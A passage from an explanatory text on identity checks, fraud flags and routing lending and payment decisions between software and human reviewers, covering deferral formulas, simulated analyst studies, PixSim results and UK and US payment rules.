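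Incode's *Government Verification Sources / System Of Record*, a vendor's guide for software developers, lists seven states where the verification service doesn't work, including California and New York. An applicant with a licence from one of them may get no match even if the licence is genuine. Temoshok and colleagues recommend using several sources, because a gap in one can affect a whole region or group. For instance, if a data provider has no records from one mobile network, everyone who uses that network will fail a phone number check.

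Income is harder to confirm than a date of birth because it changes. The lender can compare a payslip with deposits in the applicant's account, payroll data or a statement from the employer. These records cover slightly different periods and amounts. For example, a deposit shows pay after deductions, while the application form may ask for pay before deductions.

### Accept, try again or refer

If every test gives a clear result, the software usually accepts the documents and passes the data to the credit model. If it can't read an image, it asks for another while the applicant still has the document in hand. It helps if the software can identify the problem. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's tests of programs that detect specific defects in face photographs. Such programs could tell an applicant to face the light rather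 than just to try again.

The software sends a case to staff when a new image would not settle the matter, such as when two clear documents disagree. Firms also refer applicants who fail several times, under rules each firm sets for itself. Some firms let the software refuse people who fail. Temoshok and colleagues rule this out only when the software searches a whole database of faces and finds an apparent duplicate. A person must then review the match before the firm declines the applicant, because the software can wrongly match two people, such as twins.

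Unlike a fixed set of tests, reviewers can call an employer, weigh an explanation or accept an unusual document, such as a signed letter from a small firm that doesn't issue payslips. This discretion helps honest applicants with irregular circumstances, but it also gives fraudsters a chance to persuade the reviewer. NIST's rules therefore require reviewers to be trained to recognise forged documents and manipulation, and to have their skills tested every year. The rules also require controls against staff who collude with applicants.

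### A payslip that doesn't match the bank statement

Suppose the porter left a care home at the end of May and started at the hospital on 1 June. He applies for the £8,000 car loan in early July. His June payslip shows take-home pay of £2,000. His bank statement covers March to May and shows £1,500 a month from the care home.

The software reads both documents correctly and finds no sign of alteration. But they name different employers, and the pay on the payslip is a third higher than the deposits. A forged payslip that exaggerated his income would produce the same mismatch. His eligibility also depends on which income is used, because repayments would be about £200 a month and the lender's policy limits them to 12% of take-home pay. That allows £240 on his new income but only £180 on the old one.

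A well-designed system would first ask for a statement that includes June. If it shows a £2,000 deposit from the hospital, the software may be able to approve the income without staff review. But if the lender requires three matching deposits, the porter can't meet that rule until the end of August, so his file goes to an underwriter.

She asks him about the change and requests his contract. She then rings the hospital's payroll office on a number she found independently, because the number on a forged payslip might lead to an accomplice. The office confirms that it issued the payslip, so the document is genuine. The staff record matches his name and date of birth, so the payslip belongs to him. The June deposit and the contract show that the income is real and likely to continue.

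If the underwriter had relied on the mismatch alone, she would have refused a man who could afford the loan. His six-month job probation still leaves a doubt about credit risk, which no document test can resolve. She may approve the loan, offer a smaller one or wait for another payslip. She should record her reasons, including whom she called, so that a colleague can check the decision later.

### AI-generated documents

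The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, collects suspicious activity reports from banks. In November 2024, it warned that reports of suspected deepfakes (realistic media made or altered with AI) had been increasing since 2023 (FinCEN, 2024). These reports often involved identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-made and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

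The alert doesn't include a count of cases. It is based partly on suspicions, and some of the increase may be due to banks paying more attention. FinCEN asked banks to include a standard key term in future reports, which would make such cases easier to count. FinCEN (2026) also covered false identities in a July alert about fraud rings that target federal student aid. It cites an Education Department announcement that the department prevented more than $1 billion of student aid fraud in 2025. That figure covers all types of student aid fraud, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI-made documents contribute.

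AI has most clearly reduced the cost of fraud and the skill it requires. AI tools let less skilled criminals attempt frauds that used to require expertise, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI*. A document that looks right is therefore weaker evidence than it was, whether software or a person checks it. Digitally signed data, records held by the issuer and money that has arrived in an account have become more valuable as evidence by comparison.

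FinCEN reports that banks often found the fakes when they reviewed account-opening documents a second time, which means the first check had missed them. It advises firms to look for a photograph that doesn't fit the customer's age, documents that contradict each other and customers who can't substantiate their income, but says none of these signs is conclusive. The honest porter, with his two employers and unexplained rise in pay, would show at least one of these signs.

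Software that looks for forged images also misses some forgeries and flags some genuine images. Temoshok and colleagues require firms to test it on forged and genuine media, and recommend manual reviews to deal with its mistakes. But they warn that forged media can also fool staff who compare images by eye, and that no type of remote check is immune. Reviewing the image again therefore gives limited protection unless the reviewer also checks the facts behind it.

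### Honest applicants who fail

Applicants must pass every test, so small failure rates accumulate. Suppose document software rejects 3.15% of genuine documents, the face match rejects 1% of rightful owners and the check that a live person is present rejects 0.5% of real people. If the errors are independent, 4.6% of honest applicants will fail at least one test. With rates of 10%, 1% and 6%, the share rises to 16%. Some will succeed on a second try, but a new photograph won't help someone whose document the software doesn't recognise.

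Foreign documents cause this problem when the software has no model of their design or the firm has no access to the issuer's records. A woman who changes her name after marrying may have a genuine passport in one name and a bank account in another. Other people have worn documents, old phones or disabilities that make it hard to take a selfie. Software may also work less well for some groups. Temoshok and colleagues limit the rate at which software refuses rightful owners in any one group, by sex, age or skin tone, to 25% above the overall rate. If the software refuses 0.6% of rightful owners overall, it may refuse no more than 0.75% of those in any group.

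The guidelines recommend "trusted referees" for people who can't pass the ordinary checks. These are trained staff who may decide based on the applicant's circumstances. If a name only partly matches an official record, the referee must look at evidence that explains the difference, such as proof of a name change. If the software flagged possible fraud, the referee must receive a summary of the findings. The firm must record why it used a referee, what evidence the applicant presented and the reason for any refusal.

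The guidelines also allow someone who knows the applicant to vouch for them. An applicant who can't or won't use automated face matching can have a trained person compare the pictures, or receive a code by post at an address that an official source has confirmed. The code is valid for up to 21 days within the mainland United States. Waiting for a letter may suit someone opening an account, but not someone who needs a car loan within days. NIST notes that a relative could intercept the letter. Manual comparison has the weaknesses that White and colleagues found, so it widens access but is somewhat less secure.

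Much of this is optional even for organisations that follow the rules. They must give applicants a way to complain and have problems put right, and must document how they handle exceptions, but NIST only recommends that they offer trusted referees. Temoshok and colleagues suggest that when a firm accepts someone through an exception, it can reduce the risk by limiting what the new account may do or by monitoring it more closely. A bank could, for example, open an account with a low payment limit and raise the limit once the customer has supplied better evidence.

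## How cases are routed between software and staff

The lender in the earlier example used the simplest form of exception routing, with two cutoffs on one score and a referral band between them.

### Chow's rule

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who published papers in 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise characters. He worked out that such a machine should decline to name a character whenever the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from declining.

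Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and let c be the cost of declining as a share of the cost of a mistake. If the software clears the payment, it is wrong with probability p. If it blocks the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. It should therefore

- clear the payment if p < c
- block it if p > 1 − c
- decline to decide if p lies between the two.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets a penalty, c, for declining to decide a case, relative to a penalty of 1 for a wrong decision. In its example of c = 0.2, the software acts alone when p, the probability that a case is positive (fraudulent, for instance), is below 20% or above 80%, and leaves the cases in between to staff. The software only has to determine which side of each cutoff p falls on, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The band between the cutoffs narrows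 as c rises and disappears above c = 0.5.

In lending, the two mistakes have different costs, so the cutoffs are not symmetrical. On the porter's car loan, a wrong approval would lose £5,000 and a wrong refusal would forgo £1,000. Suppose that passing the file to an underwriter costs £40. If p is the risk of default, Chow's reasoning implies that the lender should refer the file rather than approve it when p × 5,000 is more than 40, or p is above 0.8%. The lender should refer it rather than refuse it when (1 − p) × 1,000 is more than 40, or p is below 96%. Almost every applicant would go to the underwriter. This result is absurd because the rule counts only the £40 cost of referral, which assumes that the underwriter always knows who will repay.

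The rule also needs accurate probabilities. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), it is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far from the true values. If the software estimates a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 15%, the case may stay outside the band and no reviewer will see it.

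### When a review is worth its cost

A better rule allows for the reviewer's own mistakes. Let s be the software's probability of error on a case and r the reviewer's probability of error on the same case. Let K be the cost of an error and R the cost of a review, including the customer's wait. An automatic decision costs s × K on average, and a reviewed one costs r × K + R. The firm should send the case to a reviewer when

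(s − r) × K > R

Suppose an error costs £2,000, a review costs £40 and the reviewer is wrong 8% of the time. If the software's error probability is 15%, review saves an average of 0.07 × £2,000 = £140, which is more than it costs. At 9%, it saves only £20, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is 10%. If false denials and defaults have different costs, the firm has to estimate how often the software and the reviewer make each kind of error, multiply each rate by the cost of that error and compare the totals.

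Under the formula, the software's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to refer a case. If the software has a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 39% chance, the review saves £20 and costs £40. Leitão and colleagues trace this objection to a 2018 paper by Madras and others, who argued that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where it is least confident. Reviewers' time may then be better spent on cases where the model is more confident but they would outperform it.

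*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a person who takes over an uncertain credit decision can't see the future outcome any better than the model could. An underwriter who rereads the same file may therefore add nothing, but the porter's underwriter learned something new by phoning the hospital.

### When staff hours run out

A firm rarely has enough staff to review every case that passes the test, so it should rank cases by net gain, (s − r) × K − R, and review them from highest to lowest until no staff hours remain. In this invented queue, each review takes half an hour and costs £40.

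| Case | Software's error | Reviewer's error | Cost of an error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan to a small business | 5% | 2% | £10,000 | £260 |
| Car loan, new employer | 15% | 8% | £2,000 | £100 |
| Small loan, blurred payslip | 20% | 15% | £1,500 | £35 |
| First loan, almost no credit history | 40% | 38% | £2,000 | £0 |
| Car loan, complete file | 9% | 8% | £2,000 | −£20 |

An underwriter with one hour should take the business loan and the car loan with the new employer, for a total gain of £360. If the firm ranked cases by the software's uncertainty, she would spend the hour on the first-time borrower and the blurred payslip, for a gain of £35. If some cases take longer than others, the firm should rank them by net gain per minute.

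In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this result for any number of people and models with fixed shares of the work. The best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each one's expected accuracy on a case and gives the case to the person or model with the highest result. The shadow price is higher for those whose time is scarcer. In the table, another half-hour of the underwriter's time is worth £35 more than it costs because it would let the underwriter read the blurred payslip.

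Limited hours also mean that the best reviewer should not get every case. Suppose a senior analyst is wrong on 2% of routine files and 10% of hard ones, while a junior analyst is wrong on 3% and 30%. There is one file of each kind, and each analyst has time for one. Together they average 0.13 errors if the senior analyst takes the hard file (0.10 + 0.03) and 0.32 if she takes the routine one (0.02 + 0.30). She is better at both, but her advantage is 20 percentage points on the hard file and only one on the routine file.

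### Learning to defer

To use the formula, a firm needs error rates for each case. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a model learns from past decisions who should decide each case. The original version trains two neural networks together. One predicts the outcome, such as whether a purchase is fraudulent, and the other chooses whether to keep that prediction or pass the case to a person. When the system keeps a case, the training penalty depends on the first network's error. When it passes a case on, the penalty depends on whether the person was wrong, and a small fixed amount is added for using their time. Over many cases, the second network learns which kinds of cases the person decides better.

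Leitão and colleagues describe several obstacles to using this method to detect fraud. It requires a person's judgement on every training case, but analysts may review only about 5% of purchases. For a whole team, it requires every analyst to judge the same cases, so ten analysts would review only a tenth as many cases as usual. Existing records are a poor substitute because the analysts mostly saw purchases the model was unsure about. The records also don't show whether declined purchases were actually fraudulent, which is known as the selective labels problem.

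Training the two networks together creates another weakness. The first network can end up poor at scoring the cases that usually go to analysts, so its score is of little use to them as advice. If half the analysts are ill, the software must decide cases it never learned to handle. Leitão and colleagues suggest first training the prediction model on all cases and then learning how to assign them.

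### Two tests with simulated analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) at Feedzai tried to overcome some of these obstacles with simulated analysts. They began with a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. A model trained on the first three months caught 57.9% of frauds at a cutoff that flagged 5% of honest applicants. They then created 50 analysts. Each gives the correct answer unless the program flips it, and the probability of a flip depends on the application's details and often on the model's score. Some analysts follow the score closely, some rely on only a few details, and some are more likely to refuse honest older applicants.

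Alves and colleagues compared three ways of routing cases in 300 scenarios with different workload limits and absences. The simplest refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to random analysts until everyone was busy, and approved the rest. The other two used a second model to predict each analyst's errors. One assigned each case in turn to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost, and the other optimised the assignments for a whole batch at once.

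The table shows a weighted total of errors, in which one missed fraud counts as much as about 19 wrongful refusals. The model alone had a total of 918.

| Team | Random analyst | Best analyst, case by case | Best assignment for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Follow the score closely | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
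| Rely on few details | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Harsher on older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

With a mixed team, the simplest method did best and cut costs by 16% to 19%. The researchers suggest that their training data contained too few frauds to predict each analyst's mistakes well. Batch assignment did better when the analysts were easier to predict. Routing by score can therefore beat a more sophisticated method that relies on bad estimates of human error, even though a score is a poor guide to who should decide.

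Analysts who followed the score closely reduced costs the least, since they tended to repeat the model's mistakes. The routing method also affected fairness. The model alone wrongly refused older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. Random assignment to the mixed team raised that ratio to about 3.4, while batch assignment left it close to three.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used similar data with teams of nine artificial analysts. One model raised alerts, and a second model and each of the nine analysts handled about a tenth of them. The method needs a judgement from only one analyst per past case. It uses these judgements to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a new alert, giving more weight to costlier mistakes. A solver then looks for the best way to assign the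 whole batch within each analyst's workload limit.

The researchers tested six combinations of alert volume and error cost and report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In one combination, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a wrongful refusal. For every 100 alerts, errors cost the equivalent of 4.58 missed frauds when the second model decided everything, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with the new one. In another combination, a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful refusal. There, the new method did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than guesses.

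Both studies, from 2023–2024, relied on simulated reviewers. In the 2024 study, each simulated analyst also had to do better, on average, than refusing every alert. The tests can therefore compare ways of dividing the work, but they can't show that real analysts improve on the software.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Feedzai (May 2025) announced that a journal had published its dataset and a tool for generating artificial analysts. The published paper, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues), still relies on simulation and cites the high cost of collecting expert judgements. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that deferral systems can perform well when trained on far fewer of these judgements.

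In one of their tests, Wu and colleagues had a real human annotator and a neural network classify noisy photographs, while the routing program learned which of them did better on which kind. This consistently produced fewer errors than assigning the photographs at random, although across the experiments the combination did not always beat the better decision-maker working alone. The program received the correct answer immediately after each decision and every mistake counted the same, whereas a bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and missing a fraud and flagging a legitimate payment have very different costs.

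Other recent work models reviewers more realistically. Dang, Montreuil and Mever (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, let the pool of reviewers change from shift to shift and their accuracy drift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes accuracy depend on how many cases a person has already handled and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for referring a case depends on how busy the reviewers are, and the system learns while it runs, from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. This is closer to a fraud team's situation than the 2024 Feedzai method, which estimates reviewers' errors in advance from past data.

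Accuracy may also depend on the type of fraud. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments when a thief has taken over the account. When a criminal has tricked the customer into paying, it assumes they stop only 55%, because the customer authorised the payment and the device looks normal. If these assumptions are roughly right, reviewing one payment can be worth much more than reviewing another with the same fraud score.

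Some cases in the referral band may not need a person. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a language model that investigates borderline card payments and writes a report on each. These investigations raised the share of frauds caught from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on another. The evaluation used samples of 500 payments, half of them fraudulent, so it gives little indication of how many false flags the system would raise in normal use.

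### Reviewing every flag loses some true ones

Requiring a person to confirm every fraud flag can let more fraud through, because reviewers sometimes release fraudulent payments that the software caught. If the software catches 90% of frauds and reviewers uphold 85% of those flags, only 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of frauds are stopped. In the earlier example of one million payments, the software flagged 900 of the 1,000 frauds. Reviewers would stop 765 of these and release 135.

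In return, they would release most of the 9,990 honest payments that the software flagged. If they wrongly stopped 3%, the figure *PixSim* assumes, about 300 would stay blocked. About 72% of blocked payments would then be fraudulent, up from one in 12. At £900 each, the 135 released frauds would cost £121,500, or about £12.50 for each honest payment released, before the bank pays its analysts. Reviewing every flag would make the bank worse off if wrongly blocking a payment costs only £10, but could pay for itself if the cost is £50 because the customer may leave.

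*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulation of computer security alerts with analysts who recognised 90% of real attacks. When they had time to review only 12% of alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When they reviewed every alert, detection fell to 88.5% and the false-alarm rate to 0.7%.

A referral band has an upper limit because, where a very high score is almost always right, the reviewer's error rate may exceed the software's, and the formula then gives no reason to refer the case. The bank can also limit the damage from reviewers' errors by requiring analysts to get evidence before they release a payment, for example by calling the customer on a number the bank already holds.

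### Hard rules that bypass the score

Some cases go to staff whatever their score. A lender might send every loan above £25,000 to an underwriter, as some of the banks in the ECB's workshops did with larger loans. The formula can justify this kind of rule. If a reviewer's error rate is two percentage points below the software's and a review costs £40, review saves money when an error costs more than £2,000. Errors on larger loans are more likely to exceed that amount. But fraudsters can get around any fixed limit by staying just below it.

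Other hard rules cover harm that isn't counted in the firm's own costs. Suppose a recently widowed customer asks to move his savings to a new account. If the transfer is a scam, the loss could ruin him even if the bank would not have to repay it. The payment may get a low fraud score because he is using his own phone and password, but if the bank's records show that he is vulnerable, a rule can send the request to someone trained to ask who suggested the transfer.

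The law requires firms to send some cases to staff, whether or not the firm thinks the review is worth its cost. This applies when a person must examine that kind of case, or when the customer has a right to human review and requests it, even if the software is more accurate.

Hard rules take up staff time before any ranking begins. If a team can review 100 cases a day and the rules send it 70, 30 places remain for the cases with the highest net gain. A firm that adds rules without hiring anyone therefore leaves less time for other reviews, which may have been more useful.

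### Random checks of cleared cases

If staff see only the cases the software refers, they can't tell what it wrongly clears until someone complains. According to *FAA Framework*, alert systems routinely send staff a random sample of payments so that staff can find new kinds of fraud. The sample must be random because the software may give a new kind of fraud a low score.

The number of checks needed depends on how much fraud the bank will tolerate among cleared payments. If 2% of these payments are fraudulent, the chance that n random checks find no fraud is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so a bank that finds no fraud in 149 checks can be 95% confident that the rate is under 2%. To show that it is under 0.1%, the bank needs 2,995 checks that find no fraud. Older checks are weaker evidence. If the rate could have risen by one percentage point since the sample, the bank must show that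 it was under 1% then to show that it is under 2% now, which takes 299 checks that find no fraud.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets out a routing rule. The software may approve or block payments in a range of scores only if random checks show that its error rate in that range is below a set limit. Staff decide the rest. In one example from a dataset of online purchases, earlier checks had found 85 frauds among 6,643 low-scoring payments. Allowing for chance, the fraud rate could have been as high as 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The software therefore approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Staff decided the other 490 and checked 308 of the approved ones. Of the payments the software approved, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

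Checks use staff time that automation is meant to save, so a firm can do too many as well as too few. With a 5% checking rate on this dataset, staff reviewed 27.0% of payments in total, because there was too little evidence to let the software decide more of them. At 10%, the total fell to 23.2%. At 20% and 30%, it rose to 29.5% and 37.6%, because the checks themselves took up more staff time.

The results also depended heavily on a stable fraud rate. When Deng allowed for the rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments the software could handle alone fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. For automatic blocking, Deng required that no more than 5% of blocked payments be honest. The checks never showed that the software met this limit on either payment dataset in the main tests, only on a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions. Deng simulated the checks using outcomes already recorded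 in public data. Real reviewers would miss some frauds, so a bank would need more checks than the simulation did.

Staff who check a random sample of automatic loan refusals can find errors in the data, such as a misread payslip, but they can't tell which applicants would have repaid.

Random cases also let a firm compare its reviewers fairly. If the routing system sends the hardest files to the senior analyst, she might be wrong on 10% of her cases while the junior analyst is wrong on 3%, and a manager who looks only at those figures will rate her the worse of the two. Alves and colleagues raise this problem in their 2024 study and suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases. The results would also show whether anyone's accuracy has changed, which is information the routing system needs to keep assigning cases well.

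## Fraud flags: from score to payment hold to release

When software flags a payment, the bank has to decide how to stop it and who should review it. In the earlier example, a customer's account sends £900 to an electronics seller late at night. The software scores the payment within milliseconds, before any money moves, based on the amount, the hour, the phone used, her usual spending and whether she has paid this seller before. Banks often combine several tools at this point. Federal Reserve Financial Services describes fixed rules and predictive models used with graph analytics, which maps links between people and accounts. A graph might show that the seller shares a phone number with three accounts that received stolen money, even if the payment looks ordinary.

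Some of the most useful evidence is about the recipient. Before a customer sends money through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, her bank queries a central directory. According to *PixSim*, the directory returns the age of the receiving account, the number of payments it has recently settled and any fraud markers that other institutions have placed on the account.

### From a delay to a freeze

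The software then chooses among actions that differ greatly in what they cost an honest customer.

| Action | What happens | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The payment goes through | None |
| Ask for confirmation | The bank sends a prompt or a code | A minute, or more if she has lost her phone |
| Hold | The payment waits for a reviewer | Hours or days |
| Decline | The bank refuses this payment, but the account still works | She has to pay another way |
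| Freeze the account | No money can leave, and sometimes none can arrive | She may be unable to buy food or pay rent |

Because most fraud flags are wrong, the choice of action matters as much as the cutoff. Freezing the account makes sense if a thief controls it, because he can respond to one declined payment by trying another. It makes much less sense if the only doubt is about a cheque the customer has just paid in, since the bank can hold the amount of the cheque and leave her the rest of her money.

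### How long a reviewer has

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which has a second or two to answer. No analyst can read a case in that time, so the decision is automatic. An analyst can review the purchase afterwards and block the card before the next purchase, and an online shop can delay sending the goods.

A bank can delay a transfer only before the money leaves. *PixSim* describes a case from the Brazilian central bank's training material in which criminals took R$863,000 from five victims. The money went first to four "mule" accounts, which are used to pass on stolen funds. The mules forwarded it within two to four minutes, and it moved through four transfers in under five hours. In 2025, Brazil's scheme for recovering such money returned only 9% of the value of the claims it accepted.

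| Payment | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | A second or two | Nothing until the bank has answered |
| Pix transfer, once held | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | Check the records and perhaps make one call |
| UK bank transfer, once held on suspicion | Up to the end of the fourth business day after the order | Speak to the customer, the other bank or the police |
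| Disputed US debit card payment | 10 business days, or up to 45 or 90 calendar days | Investigate after the money has gone |

When holds have a time limit, the length of the queue can affect which payments get reviewed. In *PixSim*, a held payment goes through by default if nobody reaches it in time. An analyst who needs seven minutes per case can finish four in the half hour allowed during the day. If ten flags reach her at once, the other six payments go through unreviewed. The hold only delays those six, though their scores may have been high enough to justify it.

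### Thieves and tricked customers

The analyst's job depends on who is making the payment. In an account takeover, a thief has got into the customer's account, so the analyst looks for a new phone, a recent password change or a login from an unusual place. The analyst then calls the customer on a number that was on file before the suspicious activity, since the thief may have changed the contact details. If the customer says she did not make the payment, the analyst can refuse it and secure the account.

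In a scam, the customer makes the payment herself. She uses her own phone and password, and she will say yes if the bank asks whether she authorised the £900, so a code or a prompt in the app does little good. The reviewer has to ask how she found the seller, whether anyone is on the phone with her and whether someone has told her what to say to the bank. Some criminals coach victims to give a false reason for the payment, so evidence about the recipient matters more than her answers. An account opened last week that has already received money from several strangers is suspicious even if the customer sounds confident.

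Federal Reserve Financial Services suggests that generative AI can help assemble this evidence by combining transactions, written notes and recordings, and can offer hypotheses about why a payment looks risky. These hypotheses give the analyst something to check, but a fluent one may make a weak flag look stronger than it is.

The analyst then releases the payment or refuses it. A release may come too late for an honest customer if the seller has sold the item to someone else during the hold. A scam victim whose payment is refused may try again through another bank. Notes of the analyst's questions and the customer's answers help whoever handles the next attempt or a later refund claim.

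### What the model learns from the outcome

The bank feeds these results back into its model, but they arrive late and some are wrong. A released payment counts as legitimate until someone complains. In *PixSim*, about a third of victims report quickly, with a median delay of 20 minutes, while the median for the rest is five days. If the bank retrains its model too soon, it will train it on some frauds labelled as legitimate payments. If it records every payment the analysts refused as a fraud, it will also train the model on their mistakes.

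Retraining can also fail because fraud is so rare. Only 0.0056% of the simulated payments were fraudulent. A standard setting stops training when the model no longer seems to improve. In six out of ten runs, it stopped training before the model had learned to recognise payments by victims. The software gave no warning, so a bank that automated its retraining could put such a model into use unless someone tested it on recent frauds first.

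When a Brazilian institution marks a customer for fraud, other institutions can see the marker, which lasts five years. Since September 2025, an institution that marks one of its own customers has also had to reject all of that person's Pix payments except returns. Rules of September 2026 made institutions responsible for the markers they create and gave customers a way to contest them, with a decision due within seven days.

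### PixSim: a fraud team with too few analysts

*PixSim*, released in September 2026, tests how the size of a fraud team affects which payments get through. It simulates 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million Pix payments a month. The developers took the pattern of payments from central bank data and adjusted four other settings until the simulation matched published figures for 2025. A model trained on the first ten days of each run scores payments from the next 20 days. A policy then allows each payment, holds it for an analyst or blocks it without review.

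The simplest policy holds payments that score above a cutoff, up to an hourly limit. A second policy also blocks the highest-scoring payments automatically. A third raises the cutoff as the queue grows, so analysts see fewer but more suspicious payments. The table gives averages over 20 runs as shares of the money that victims sent or tried to send.

| Policy | Lost, six analysts | Lost, three analysts | Stopped at the victim's bank, six analysts | Stopped at the victim's bank, three analysts |
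|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hold above a cutoff | 40.8% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 22.2% |
| Hold, and block the highest scores | 12.1% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| Raise the cutoff as the queue grows | 22.1% | 31.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% |

Automatic blocking did best with six analysts because it removed the most suspicious payments without using any staff time. Its advantage in total losses disappeared with three analysts, who received as many flags as the six had. Under that policy, 77% of the flags expired unread, compared with 12% when the cutoff rose as the queue grew.

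The last two columns are more relevant to a single bank. The simulation applies one policy to every payment in the country, including the transfers that mules make with stolen money, so much of the money the policy saves is stopped during these later transfers. A bank acting alone can't rely on that. At the victim's own bank, three analysts stopped far more with the cutoff that rose with the queue (40.2%) than with the fixed cutoff (24.4%).

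The timing of analysts' hours mattered as well as the number of analysts. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day instead of following the flow of flags, the share of flags that expired under the automatic-blocking policy rose from 2% to 52%, and losses rose from 12% to 27%. A bank could avoid these increases by scheduling analysts to match the flow of flags, without hiring anyone or buying a better model.

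Automatic blocking needs a good fraud score. In the main test, automatic blocking refused only 43 honest payments in 20 days, while the analysts working under the same policy refused 361. When the developers degraded the score until it ranked a fraud above an honest payment only 70% of the time, the policy blocked about 423,000 honest payments. The estimated harm to honest customers was more than seven times the money victims had at stake.

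These results depend on how the simulated analysts behave, which nobody measured. The developers assumed a median review time of six minutes because they found no public figure. They also assumed the success rates and each type's share of fraud: analysts stop 85% of account takeovers (21% of fraud), 55% of ordinary scams (63%), 50% of scams in which the criminal asks for a "mistaken" payment back (8%), and 60% of frauds that swap a shop's QR code (8%). If flags had the same mix, analysts would stop about 61% of the frauds they read. If real analysts take twice as long or rarely recognise scams, a team of six would achieve much less.

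The simulated recovery rate for contested money in 2025 was 9.6%, fairly close to the actual 9.0%. The simulation underestimated the rate for the early months of 2026, at 11.4% against an actual 14.2%. Its criminals and mule accounts may also be easier to spot than real ones. *PixSim* is therefore better evidence that a policy should respond to queue length than of how much fraud any real team would stop.

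### British rules on delays and refunds

British banks must normally deliver a transfer in sterling by the end of the next business day. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let a bank take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has brought the payment about through fraud or dishonesty. If the bank receives an order on Monday, it must have those grounds by the end of Tuesday and can then delay the payment until the end of Friday. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, in order to decide whether to pay.

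The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. The bank is liable for any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay. The regulations do not set a score that counts as reasonable grounds. A bank that delays every flagged payment for four days without reviewing any would struggle to show that it had grounds in each case or needed the time for enquiries.

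The refund scheme for scam victims gives banks a financial reason to use this power. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's rules, as they took effect on 7 October 2024, the victim's bank must normally refund her within five business days of her claim. It can pause this deadline to gather information but must decide by the end of the 35th business day. It may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can't do either if she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself from the scam. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

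In the earlier example, the sending bank stopped a £900 payment when the risk of fraud was above 1.1%. If it shares the loss equally with the receiving bank, that threshold doubles to about 2.2%. The sending bank is still far stricter than it would be if the victim bore the whole loss, because its only reasons to intervene would then be its reputation and its duties to customers. Sharing the loss also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts.

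### Disputes under US Regulation E

American law gives customers the right to have a payment investigated after it is made. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a customer reports a payment she did not authorise, her bank must investigate, decide whether an error occurred and tell her the result within ten business days. If the bank credits her with the disputed amount in the meantime, it can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments, including debit card purchases in shops and transfers within 30 days of the first deposit into an account.

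The bank can't reject the claim unless it has investigated in good faith and has a reasonable basis for its conclusion. At a minimum, it must review its own records on the alleged error. These protections generally don't help a customer who was tricked into sending the money herself, because the law treats that payment as authorised. An American scam victim may therefore have no right to a refund where a British bank would have to pay one.

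### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that Bank of America had replaced these investigations with a filter. During the pandemic, the bank ran prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) says that until September 2020, staff handling reports of stolen benefits could compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, look at cash machine footage or contact the customer. Claims surged that summer.

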